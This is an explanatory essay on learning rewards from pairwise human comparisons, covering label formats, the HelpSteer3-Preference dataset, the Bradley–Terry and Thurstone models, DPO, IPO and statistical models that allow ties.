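# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons: what the labels record and how annotators' judgements are combined

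## What a pairwise comparison records and how a reward is learned from it

Learning from pairwise comparisons teaches an AI system what people want when nobody can write it down as a rule. People choose which of two options they prefer, usually two answers to the same request. A statistical model turns many of these judgements into a numerical score, the reward, and developers then train the system to give answers with a high reward. Measurement by comparison is much older than AI, and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave it a mathematical form in 1927. Learning from comparisons has been part of the usual training of chatbots since the early 2020s, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

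Suppose a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One answer names Spain and puts the final in Munich on 13 July. The other names England and puts it in Berlin on 14 July. Spain won in Berlin on 14 July, so the first answer has two mistakes and the second has one. The first is still better because it names the right winner, which is what the user asked about. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to instruct its annotators, the people who judge the answers. Its dataset, from the chip company NVIDIA, contains about 40,000 comparisons.

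An annotator's verdict on this pair can be recorded in four ways. The table also shows an invented pair of correct answers that differ only in a word or two. The slider values are invented too.

| Label format | Possible values | Euro 2024 pair | Two nearly identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (binary label) | first, second | first | first or second: the annotator has to pick |
| Three-valued label | preferred, inverse, indifferent | preferred | indifferent |
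| Graded label | steps from "first much better" to "second much better" | first better | slightly better, or the middle step if there is one |
| Continuous label | any number from −100 to 100, positive if the first is better | 70 | 2 |

A forced choice can make the two pairs look the same. A three-valued label distinguishes them, but it would give the Euro 2024 pair the same label as a pair with one excellent answer and one gibberish answer. Grades and numbers can distinguish those pairs too, if annotators mean the same thing by them.

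The meaning of a graded label depends heavily on whether the scale allows a tie. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-step scale with a tie at the centre and an eight-step scale, from Anthropic's early work, without one. Anthropic reduced the eight steps to a binary label for training. HelpSteer3-Preference uses six steps, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero. Annotators who consider two responses tied are instructed to slightly prefer the shorter one, so some of the mildest labels in the dataset are probably ties recorded as preferences for the shorter response.

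### Collecting the comparisons

Developers publish little about how they gather human preference data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human datasets released for models. HelpSteer3-Preference gives outsiders about as good a view of the process as they can get.

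Wang and colleagues took their prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. They had 17 language models write the answers, with two different models answering each prompt. Lambert recommends using answers from the model under training or its close relatives instead. Each family of models has its own writing habits, and comparisons between other models' answers may be a poor guide to them. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that a single model's default answers are too similar for training methods to learn the range of people's preferences from them. Annotators cannot express a preference about a difference that the pair does not contain, so the paper's dataset, Community Alignment, uses a sampling method designed to make the candidate answers differ from one another.

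In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators read the conversation so far and the two candidate answers. They first grade each answer alone, from 1 to 5, on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then pick a step on the comparison scale, or "neither response is valid", and give their reasons in a sentence or two. They may search the web but may not consult a language model. The instructions rank helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity should normally decide only between answers that tie on everything else.

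*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, instead asked participants to choose the answer they would prefer to receive, and its instructions avoided presenting more personalisation as desirable. In a data file, these labels look much like those based on a rulebook, since both use a scale of five or six steps from one answer to the other, but they record what people like rather than how they apply the rules.

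If an annotator tends to favour the answer on the left, and one model's answers always appear there, that model will look better than it is. Shuffling the answers stops this habit from helping one model, though it still adds noise to the labels. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three human annotators saw the pairs in random order without knowing which model had written which answer, and language-model judges saw every pair twice, once in each order. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues instead checked the resulting labels. The average label is −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95, so neither side has much of an advantage overall, although the average could also be near zero because annotators' opposite habits cancel out.

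The number of people who judge each pair varies a lot:

- Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, takes the vote of the visitor who asked.
- HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five annotators per pair.
- MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, has four: two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers.
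- *HPSv3* (2025), which deals with generated images, has 9 to 19 for each pair in most of its data.
- Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts on which at least ten people gave their judgement.

Researchers screen annotators before the judging and filter the judgements afterwards. Annotators for HPSv3 had to correctly judge at least 16 of 20 image pairs that professional artists had already labelled. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. After collection, they removed every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept the three labels that agreed most closely, and dropped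 the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

The labels that remain after filtering agree very well, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues rightly attribute part of this to the filtering, which removes dissenting labels. The 0.89 therefore does not measure how much the 6,400 annotators, from 77 countries and regions, agreed before filtering.

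Collecting human preferences is expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small, with deliveries spread over about six weeks and early batches that are often unusable. Many new teams, Lambert adds, skip human data and let a language model judge. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets from 2023, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Wang and colleagues object that the judge's accuracy limits the quality of such a dataset (GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences) and that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. The accuracy figure is now dated, as is GPT-4, but the concern about self-preference does not depend on it. *TaP* (2025) has at least five different language models judge each pair, which should reduce the effect of any one model's biases, but not of biases they share. Some pairs need no judge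 because, as Lambert points out, a developer working on mathematics can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

### Why people compare and do not score

Comparing two answers avoids a problem with marking each answer out of five, which is that people use marks differently. Suppose a strict annotator gives two answers a 2 and a 3, and a lenient one gives the same two answers a 4 and a 5. They agree about which is better, but if we pool their marks, the lenient annotator's mark for the worse answer is higher than the strict annotator's mark for the better one. If each mark is the answer's reward plus a personal offset, the offset cancels when one person compares two answers, because it is the same for both. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparison for *Chatbot Arena* because they saw no way to hold some 90,000 users to one grading standard. *TaP* also uses comparison, for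 its greater precision, even though its judges are language models and comparison has a higher cost.

Comparing answers is also easier than writing good ones to serve as examples. Most of us can recognise a better poem, or a better explanation of a tax form, than we could produce.

The drawback is that a comparison doesn't record how good either answer is in absolute terms. The preferred answer is only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button for such cases. HelpSteer3-Preference has a "neither response is valid" option, but Wang and colleagues delete the pairs marked that way before training, because a difference in reward can't represent that both answers are bad.

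Comparing answers can also involve scoring them. The HelpSteer3-Preference instructions tie the strength of a preference to the difference between the two helpfulness grades: "slightly better" goes with a difference of at most 1, "better" with 1 or 2, and "much better" with 2 or more. An annotator who follows them is comparing two answers partly by subtracting two scores. The subtraction removes any constant amount by which an annotator grades too high or too low, but it doesn't correct for some people using the whole range from 1 to 5 while others stay between 3 and 4.

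### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them start from the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out for chess tournaments in the 1920s. Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of the two options and d = r₁ − r₂ for the reward gap. Then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

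When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. When the rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. This S-shaped logistic curve is an assumption about how people choose. Thurstone's normal curve is an alternative and, suitably rescaled, differs from it by less than one percentage point.

Nobody observes the rewards. Training finds them by working backwards from the labels, with a penalty for every label that the current rewards made improbable. Let p be the probability from the formula, and let y be 1 if the annotator chose the first option and 0 if they chose the second. The penalty, or log-loss, is

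L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

| Reward gap d | Chance of choosing the better option | Loss if the annotator does | Loss if the annotator does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A confident wrong prediction raises the loss far more than a confident correct one lowers it. This asymmetry lets the method estimate the size of a gap from labels that record only which option was chosen. Suppose 100 people judge one pair, 73 choose the first option, and the current estimate of the gap is 1. Each label moves the estimate in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of that choice, here 0.73. The 73 labels for the first option each push the estimate up by 0.27, and the other 27 each pull it down by 0.73. Both sides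 total about 19.7, so the estimate stays where it is. If 88 people had chosen the first option, the estimate would settle at about 2.

The model therefore learns how strong a preference is from how often people disagree. If all 100 people choose the first option, no finite gap between the two rewards minimises the loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows. This matters because many training sets have only one verdict for each pair. In practice, the gaps stay limited because similar pairs elsewhere in the data went the other way and because training stops early. Wang and colleagues go through their data only once, since models trained with this kind of loss are known to overfit (memorise the particular labels) on a second pass.

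Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the gap between any two unchanged, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. The probabilities and losses also stay the same, so no number of comparisons can determine c. Chiang and colleagues, who use the formula to rank whole models, deal with this by fixing one model's score at zero. When the rewards are for answers to prompts, each prompt can have its own constant, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A poem with a reward of 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe, written for another prompt, with a reward of 2. Multiplying the rewards, however, does change the probabilities. Doubling them turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%, which can be checked against the data.

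The formula also accepts labels other than 0 and 1. Chiang and colleagues write theirs for any value from 0 to 1, so a tie can be labelled 0.5, and a soft label such as 0.6 can express a probability instead of a verdict. Using 0.5 is not necessarily the right way to treat a tie, and some models give ties a probability of their own.

### From labels to a trained system

The system will write answers that people haven't judged, so developers train a reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a number. Wang and colleagues built theirs from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model. They added a layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token (word fragment) of the answer into a single reward. For each pair, the reward model scores both answers, the log-loss is calculated from the difference between the two rewards, and training adjusts the network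 to reduce the loss. They used a variant of the loss that gives more weight to pairs with a stronger recorded preference.

The second step is reinforcement learning. The policy, as the model under training is known, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise

average reward − β · (distance from the starting model)

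where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted, and β sets the price of drifting. Without this brake the policy would soon find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Wang and colleagues set β at 0.01 and had the policy write four answers to each prompt. Their algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. If the four rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first answer gets 2 − 0.67 = 1.33 and becomes more likely, the last gets −1.33 and becomes less likely, and the middle two get 0. Add 5 to all four rewards and these numbers do not move. The constant that the comparisons could not determine turns out not to matter here either.

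A reward model that does better on a test of choosing between answers can still produce a much weaker policy. On RM-Bench, which tests how well reward models pick the right answer, a reward model trained only on the multilingual part of the data scored 82.4%, while one trained on the English-language parts scored 79.9%. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which a language model judges the answers, training with the English-language reward model raised the policy's score from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8.

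Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. For any reward r, the policy that does best at the penalised aim above is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

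r(x,y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which no computer could work out. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same constant for both answers in a pair, and constants drop out of the gap:

d = β · (log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

The two models can compute every probability in this expression. Substituting it into the log-loss trains the policy directly on the labels. If β is 0.5 and training has multiplied the odds of the first answer against the second by e² (about 7.4), then d is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the policy implies that 73% of choices will go to the first answer.

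DPO is simpler to run, but it learns only from the answers in the dataset, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers and scoring them. Wang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because leave-one-out had done substantially better than DPO in their earlier work on HelpSteer2-Preference, the predecessor of this dataset. The choice of method matters less where label quality is concerned, because both methods normally start from the same loss and either will learn the wrong thing from a label that doesn't match what the annotator thought.

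### What to record, and how to combine annotators

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what to ask annotators. Some think a forced choice is enough because it is quick, nearly everyone can make one, and the strength of a preference can be estimated from how often people choose each option. Others reply that an annotator who has no preference but must pick one adds noise, or a vote for the shorter answer, and that one judgement per pair doesn't provide the frequencies needed to estimate strength. They would add a "no preference" option, a scale of grades, or a continuous measure. Each of these also assumes that people use the extra options consistently.

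The other dispute is over how to combine several people's judgements of the same pair. Suppose five annotators give −3, −2, −2, 1 and 3 on the HelpSteer3-Preference scale. The published procedure keeps −3, −2 and −2, averages them to −2.33 and rounds to −2, so the first answer is labelled "better". The average of all five is −0.6, a weaker preference than "slightly better". A majority vote records only that the first answer wins. A soft label records the share of annotators who preferred the first answer, 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4 in the Bradley–Terry formula. If three annotators give −1, −1 and 1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues treat such pairs as ties and leave them out of training, although the scale had no option for a tie.

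Other projects handle disagreement between annotators differently. *HPSv3* trains on the image pairs where confidence in the annotators' shared verdict exceeds 95%. *ResponseRank* trains on one of the four MultiPref labels, picked at random, and tests against the majority. Community Alignment gathers many people's judgements on the same prompts so that researchers can study how preferences differ. Which approach is sensible depends on why the two dissenters in the example disagreed with the majority. They may have misread an answer, in which case their labels are errors to filter out, or they may have understood both answers and had different preferences.

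## The case for asking only which option is better

Annotators can make a forced choice quickly, with one click and no rubric for what "much better" means. They also don't need to use a grading scale in the same way, because the choice depends only on which answer each of them thinks is better. An annotator who uses the whole range of grades and one who stays near the middle will make the same choice if they prefer the same answer.

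Supporters of the forced choice argue that the share of people who pick each answer can show how much better one answer is, even though a single choice doesn't record this. Anyone who knows how that share depends on the gap in quality between the answers can use it to estimate the gap.

### Thurstone's model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone derived such a curve for things like handwriting samples and children's drawings, whose quality no instrument can measure. As he noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, the method uses the proportions of similar judgements, and nobody has to know which judgements were correct.

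Thurstone started from the observation that people are inconsistent. The same handwriting strikes the same person as a little better on one occasion and a little worse on another. Each option therefore has a felt value, which is its true value s plus some normally distributed noise, and the person picks whichever option feels better at that moment. "Equal" is not an allowed answer. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every option, and the noise on one option is independent of the noise on the other. The difference between two felt values is then also normal, with mean s₁ − s₂ and standard deviation √(σ² + σ²) = 1.414σ, so

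P(first preferred) = Φ((s₁ − s₂) / 1.414σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. Read backwards, this becomes

s₁ − s₂ = 1.414σ · z

with z chosen so that Φ(z) matches the observed choice rate. If 73% of choices go to the first option, z is 0.61 and the gap is 0.87σ. If 90% do, z is 1.28 and the gap is 1.81σ.

The gaps are measured in units of noise, so the same preference rate can reflect different gaps if the noise varies between options. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in which the noise is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the second gap is 1.5 times the first. Similarly, if people's reactions to a chatbot's poems fluctuate more than their reactions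 to its arithmetic, a 71% preference between two poems reflects a wider gap than a 71% preference between two calculations.

### Gumbel noise and Luce's choice axiom

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same account with a different kind of noise, the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The chance that Gumbel noise ε is at most x is e^(−e^(−x)). Take an option with reward r and felt value r + ε, and define

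t = e^(−(r + ε))

A higher felt value means a smaller t, so picking the option that feels best is the same as picking the one with the smallest t. With Gumbel noise, t has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate e^r. When two such events are pending, the chance that the first happens first is its share of the combined rate:

P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

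Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley and adds a reason to prefer Gumbel noise. If someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, the chance that they pick coffee should presumably stay the same when there are ten of each. Yellott proved that, among models of Thurstone's type, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this.

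The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming any noise in people's judgements. Under his choice axiom, removing some options leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If people choose A, B and C at rates of 50%, 30% and 20%, then without C they should choose A at a rate of 50/(50 + 30) = 62.5%. If we give each option a strength proportional to its rate and write that strength as e^r, the axiom for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula.

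The best-known objection to the axiom involves buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. We would expect half of the commuters to keep driving, but the axiom keeps the car and the red bus at equal odds. Since the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options ends up with a third of the commuters. Annotators who see only two answers at a time never face this situation, but the axiom also requires odds to multiply along a chain of pairs, which can be checked. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this property to I. J. Good in 1955.

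Reading the Bradley–Terry curve backwards takes one line:

d = log[p / (1 − p)]

A choice rate of 73% gives a gap of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A rate of 90% gives 2.2, and a rate of 55% gives 0.2. With N judgements, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(N·p·(1 − p)), which is smallest when people are evenly split. This supports forcing a choice on close pairs. The choices of a hundred people who each feel they are nearly guessing can still give an estimate of a small gap with a standard error of 0.2, provided that they choose the better option more often than the worse one. Thurstone assumed that they do, but conceded that this is probably not quite true of very small differences.

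### When each pair gets one judgement

Estimating how often people choose one option over another requires repeated choices. Chatbot Arena has many because it compares whole models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a typical dataset for reward models, each answer appears in only one pair, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N unrelated rewards takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. A dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference has roughly 80,000 answers and 40,000 comparisons, while N log N is about 900,000 before any constant factor.

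We can estimate one function that gives the reward of any answer from its features, even if each pair is judged only once. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, all for different prompts, the two answers differ only in that one cites a source. If a different annotator judges each pair and 73 of the 100 choose the answer with the source, then citing a source adds about 1 to an answer's reward. The 73% is a choice rate for the feature, since one judgement can't give a rate for a single pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and this example is the simplest case. A neural network has to learn the useful features itself, but it pools evidence across similar pairs in the same way.

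Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained like this will approach the true reward gaps as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every answer has one fixed true reward, which varies smoothly with the numerical description of the answer that the network receives.
- Annotators deviate from that reward at random, and the difference between their deviations on the two answers follows the logistic curve, with the same spread for every pair.
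- Few of the comparisons are so lopsided that the result is almost certain.
- Training gets close to the best possible fit.

The first assumption fails if the description leaves out something that people cared about. A network that doesn't encode when the Euro 2024 final took place can't learn that annotators mark down answers with the wrong date. The second is Thurstone's equal-noise assumption again, and I see little reason to expect it to hold across poems, code and medical questions. Without it, we can't tell from choices between answers to the same prompt how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a loss on another.

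The second assumption also treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared reward. In Sun and colleagues' account, each annotator is perfectly consistent, and the only randomness is in who judges the pair. A choice rate of 73% then means that 27% of people would pick the other answer every time.

Even when all the assumptions hold, individual labels are often wrong. In one calculation, where the rewards of a model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry curve, only 67.5% of forced choices go to the better answer. That share rises when the rewards vary more or the annotators are more discerning. The method can tolerate many wrong labels because the errors partly cancel across similar pairs, but only if they aren't all in the same direction.

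### Transitivity and finite estimates

Any model that gives each option a single reward also limits which choice rates can occur together. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V both imply strong stochastic transitivity: if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. With rates of 75% and 67%, the third must be at least 75%. (Bradley–Terry is stricter and requires 86%.)

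Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, use rock-paper-scissors as the standard counterexample, since each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. No set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. They also note that ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own choice rate, while Bradley–Terry describes all 45 with nine numbers. Using so few numbers makes it possible to learn from sparse data, but it is harmless only if preferences line up along one scale.

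The data may not yield a single finite estimate of the options' rewards. Lester Ford worked out the conditions in 1957. First, the comparisons must connect all the options, directly or through others, because otherwise the gap in reward between two unconnected groups could be any size. Second, no group of options can have won every comparison against the rest. If A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, then A has never lost, and the fit keeps improving as A's reward rises. One win for C over A would make all three rewards finite.

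If every answer had its own separate reward, the usual preference dataset would fail both conditions about as badly as possible, because each pair has no answers in common with the others and one of its two answers wins every comparison it appears in. Shared features connect the pairs, but they don't entirely remove the second problem. If all 100 annotators in the earlier example had chosen the answer with a source, the estimated value of citing one would have been infinite.

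### Where the choice rates run out

Recovering strength from choice rates works well for moderate gaps and badly for large ones.

| Reward gap (Bradley–Terry) | Choice rate | Judgements needed to estimate the gap to within about 0.5 | Gap from the same choice rate with normal noise, scaled to agree at 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 80 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 180 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2,400 | 4.0 |
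| 8 | 99.97% | 48,000 | 5.5 |

Five annotators would all agree 97% of the time if the gap were 5 and 99.8% if it were 8. Larger panels don't help much, because people make slips. If one label in a hundred is a misclick, a true gap of 5 will look like 4.1 and a true gap of 8 like 4.6. When a choice is nearly unanimous, the estimated gap depends mostly on the assumed shape of the noise, as the last column of the table shows. As Hamilton and colleagues note, the normal and logistic curves usually fit data about equally well, but they imply different gaps for such a choice.

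When nearly everyone picks the same option, forced choices give us almost no way to tell how much better it is. Nearly everyone will prefer a correct drug dose to a lethal one, and a tidy answer to the same answer with every line printed twice. The first gap is much wider, but both choice rates are close to 100%.

Perfect agreement is worse still, since the Bradley–Terry formula then requires an infinite gap between the two answers' scores. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy then never gives the losing answer, however large the penalty β for drifting from the starting model. A small group of annotators can also agree by chance when people in general do not. If 80% of people prefer an answer, five annotators will all choose it 33% of the time, and a single annotator always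 produces a rate of 0% or 100%.

They demonstrated the effect in a toy problem with three options, where each pair was compared once and one option beat both others. DPO learned to always choose the winner at every β they tried. They did not test language models, where early stopping and shared features would soften the effect, but large datasets contain many answers that appeared once and lost.

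### Regularisation and IPO

The standard remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large rewards. Fang and colleagues note that a ridge penalty, which grows with the square of the rewards, guarantees a finite estimate whatever the results, but it doesn't recover the strength of the preference. For a single pair with one label, adding 0.05·d² to the log-loss, where d is the reward gap between the two options, gives an estimated gap of 1.6. Adding 0.005·d² instead gives 3.4. The annotator's label is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the developer's choice of penalty.

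Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF gets much of this protection by accident. Its reward models never reach the infinite rewards that perfectly consistent labels call for, and this underfitting keeps the policy near its starting point. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses the protection. Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer, minus the usual price for drifting. A probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous choices no longer have unlimited pull. Let y₁ be the preferred answer, and let h be the amount by which training has raised its log-odds against y₂:

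h = log[π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x)] − log[π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

If β is 0.5, the target for h is 1, so training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e, about 2.7, and then stops. When annotators disagree, their labels push h in opposite directions, and the best h for a single pair with choice rate p is (2p − 1)/(2β). A choice rate of 73% produces 46% of the maximum shift, and a rate of 90% produces 80%. Rates of 99.3% and 99.97%, which correspond to gaps of 5 and 8, produce 98.7% and 99.9%. IPO therefore barely distinguishes these two gaps, which seems right to me, given how little the labels contain about them.

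IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, so it can also handle cyclic preferences, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. But because its target is fixed, a policy can reach an IPO loss of zero on a pair and still rank the worse answer higher, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). If the starting model favours the worse answer at odds of 7.4 to 1 and β is 0.5, the loss reaches zero when those odds fall to 2.7 to 1.

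### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues reply, more radically, that some uses of a reward model don't require the sizes of the gaps between rewards. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Stretching or squeezing the gaps doesn't change which answer the system keeps, as long as the rewards stay in the same order.

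If only the order matters, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry loss either. Sun and colleagues split up the pairs, label each answer as a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They compared this with Bradley–Terry training in more than 12,000 runs, with six base models and up to 40,000 labels per run, and tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally picked better answers, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

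The labels in these experiments came from existing reward models with artificial noise, so the results don't show how well either method works on labels that reflect real annotators' habits. The test also used only the order of the rewards, which is all the classifier needs to get right.

Reinforcement learning does use the sizes of the rewards, as well as their order. In the earlier leave-one-out example, with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, training made the two middle answers neither more nor less likely. If the top reward rises from 2 to 8, the order is unchanged, but each middle answer is now 2 below the average of the other three, so training makes both less likely.

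## The case for allowing "no preference" as an answer

Some pairs are too close for an annotator to tell apart. Theories of preference had generally assumed that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people can't notice very small differences. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, retells Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, the first with one cube's worth of sugar and each later one with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but will clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

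Luce called such a pattern of preferences a semiorder. It has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- Someone who prefers A to B and C to D also prefers A to D, or C to B.
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to any fourth option D, or prefers D to C.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for a finite set of options, these conditions hold exactly when we can give each option a reward such that the person prefers A to B whenever A's reward is higher by more than a fixed threshold.

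Suppose the coffee drinker's threshold is half a cube. If we force a choice between two neighbouring cups, the drinker can only guess, and a hundred such choices will split about evenly. The same is true of cups 40 steps apart, so the Bradley–Terry model will estimate both gaps as about zero. A "no preference" answer records that the gap is below the threshold. Comparisons with other cups can then show which of two such cups is better. If the drinker prefers the first cup to the 52nd but has no preference between the second and the 52nd, the first cup must be better than the second.

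### A noisy threshold

Real annotators are less consistent than the coffee drinker, so a usable model needs noise as well as a threshold. Glenn and David published the first one in 1960, using Thurstone's scale. In their model, the annotator feels a difference equal to the true gap plus normally distributed noise, and declares a tie if that difference lies between −t and t. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) describes the same model and says it was needed because existing methods did not let judges declare a tie, ignored ties, or divided them between the two options.

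Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley–Terry model in 1967, replacing the normal noise with logistic noise. If the threshold on the felt difference is log θ, with θ at least 1, then

P(first) = e^d / (e^d + θ)

P(second) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(first) · P(second)

When θ = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Two equally good answers tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is 67% for θ = 5.

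If θ = 5 and the true reward gap is 1, the first answer wins with probability 2.72/7.72, or 35%, the second wins with probability 1/14.6, or 7%, and the remaining 58% of judgements are ties. A developer could fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to these labels by splitting the ties at random or by dropping them. Splitting them gives the first answer 35 + 29 = 64% of the choices, and the fitted gap is log(0.64/0.36), or 0.58, which is too small. Dropping them gives the first answer 84% of the remaining choices, and the fitted gap is 1.64, which is too large.

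| True gap | First / tie / second (θ = 5) | Fitted gap, ties split | Fitted gap, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% / 64% / 11% | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 35% / 58% / 7% | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 80% / 19% / 1% | 2.15 | 4.40 |
| 5 | 97% / 3% / 0.1% | 4.06 | 6.58 |

Splitting the ties keeps the better answer ahead in every row but distorts the sizes of the gaps. Rescaling the rewards can't correct this, because the distortion is proportionally larger for small gaps. The fitted gaps also don't add up. If A is 1 better than B and B is 1 better than C, splitting the ties gives a gap of 0.58 for each neighbouring pair but 1.30 for A and C, so no single set of rewards fits all three.

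Splitting ties at random at least favours neither answer. A tie-breaking rule such as HelpSteer3-Preference's, which picks the shorter response, can reverse the order of the two answers. If all the ties in the example (58%) went to the second answer because it was shorter, binary labels would record it as the winner 65% of the time, and the worse answer would get the higher reward.

### Davidson's model

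Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970, starting from Luce's choice axiom, which sets the odds between two answers at the ratio of their strengths, e^(r₁) and e^(r₂). Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson kept the two strengths as weights and gave a tie a weight of ν times their geometric mean:

first : second : tie = e^(r₁) : e^(r₂) : ν√(e^(r₁) · e^(r₂))

Dividing all three by the geometric mean leaves only the reward gap:

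first : second : tie = e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν

Each outcome's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. Two equal answers tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so ν = 4 gives the same 67% as θ = 5 did above.

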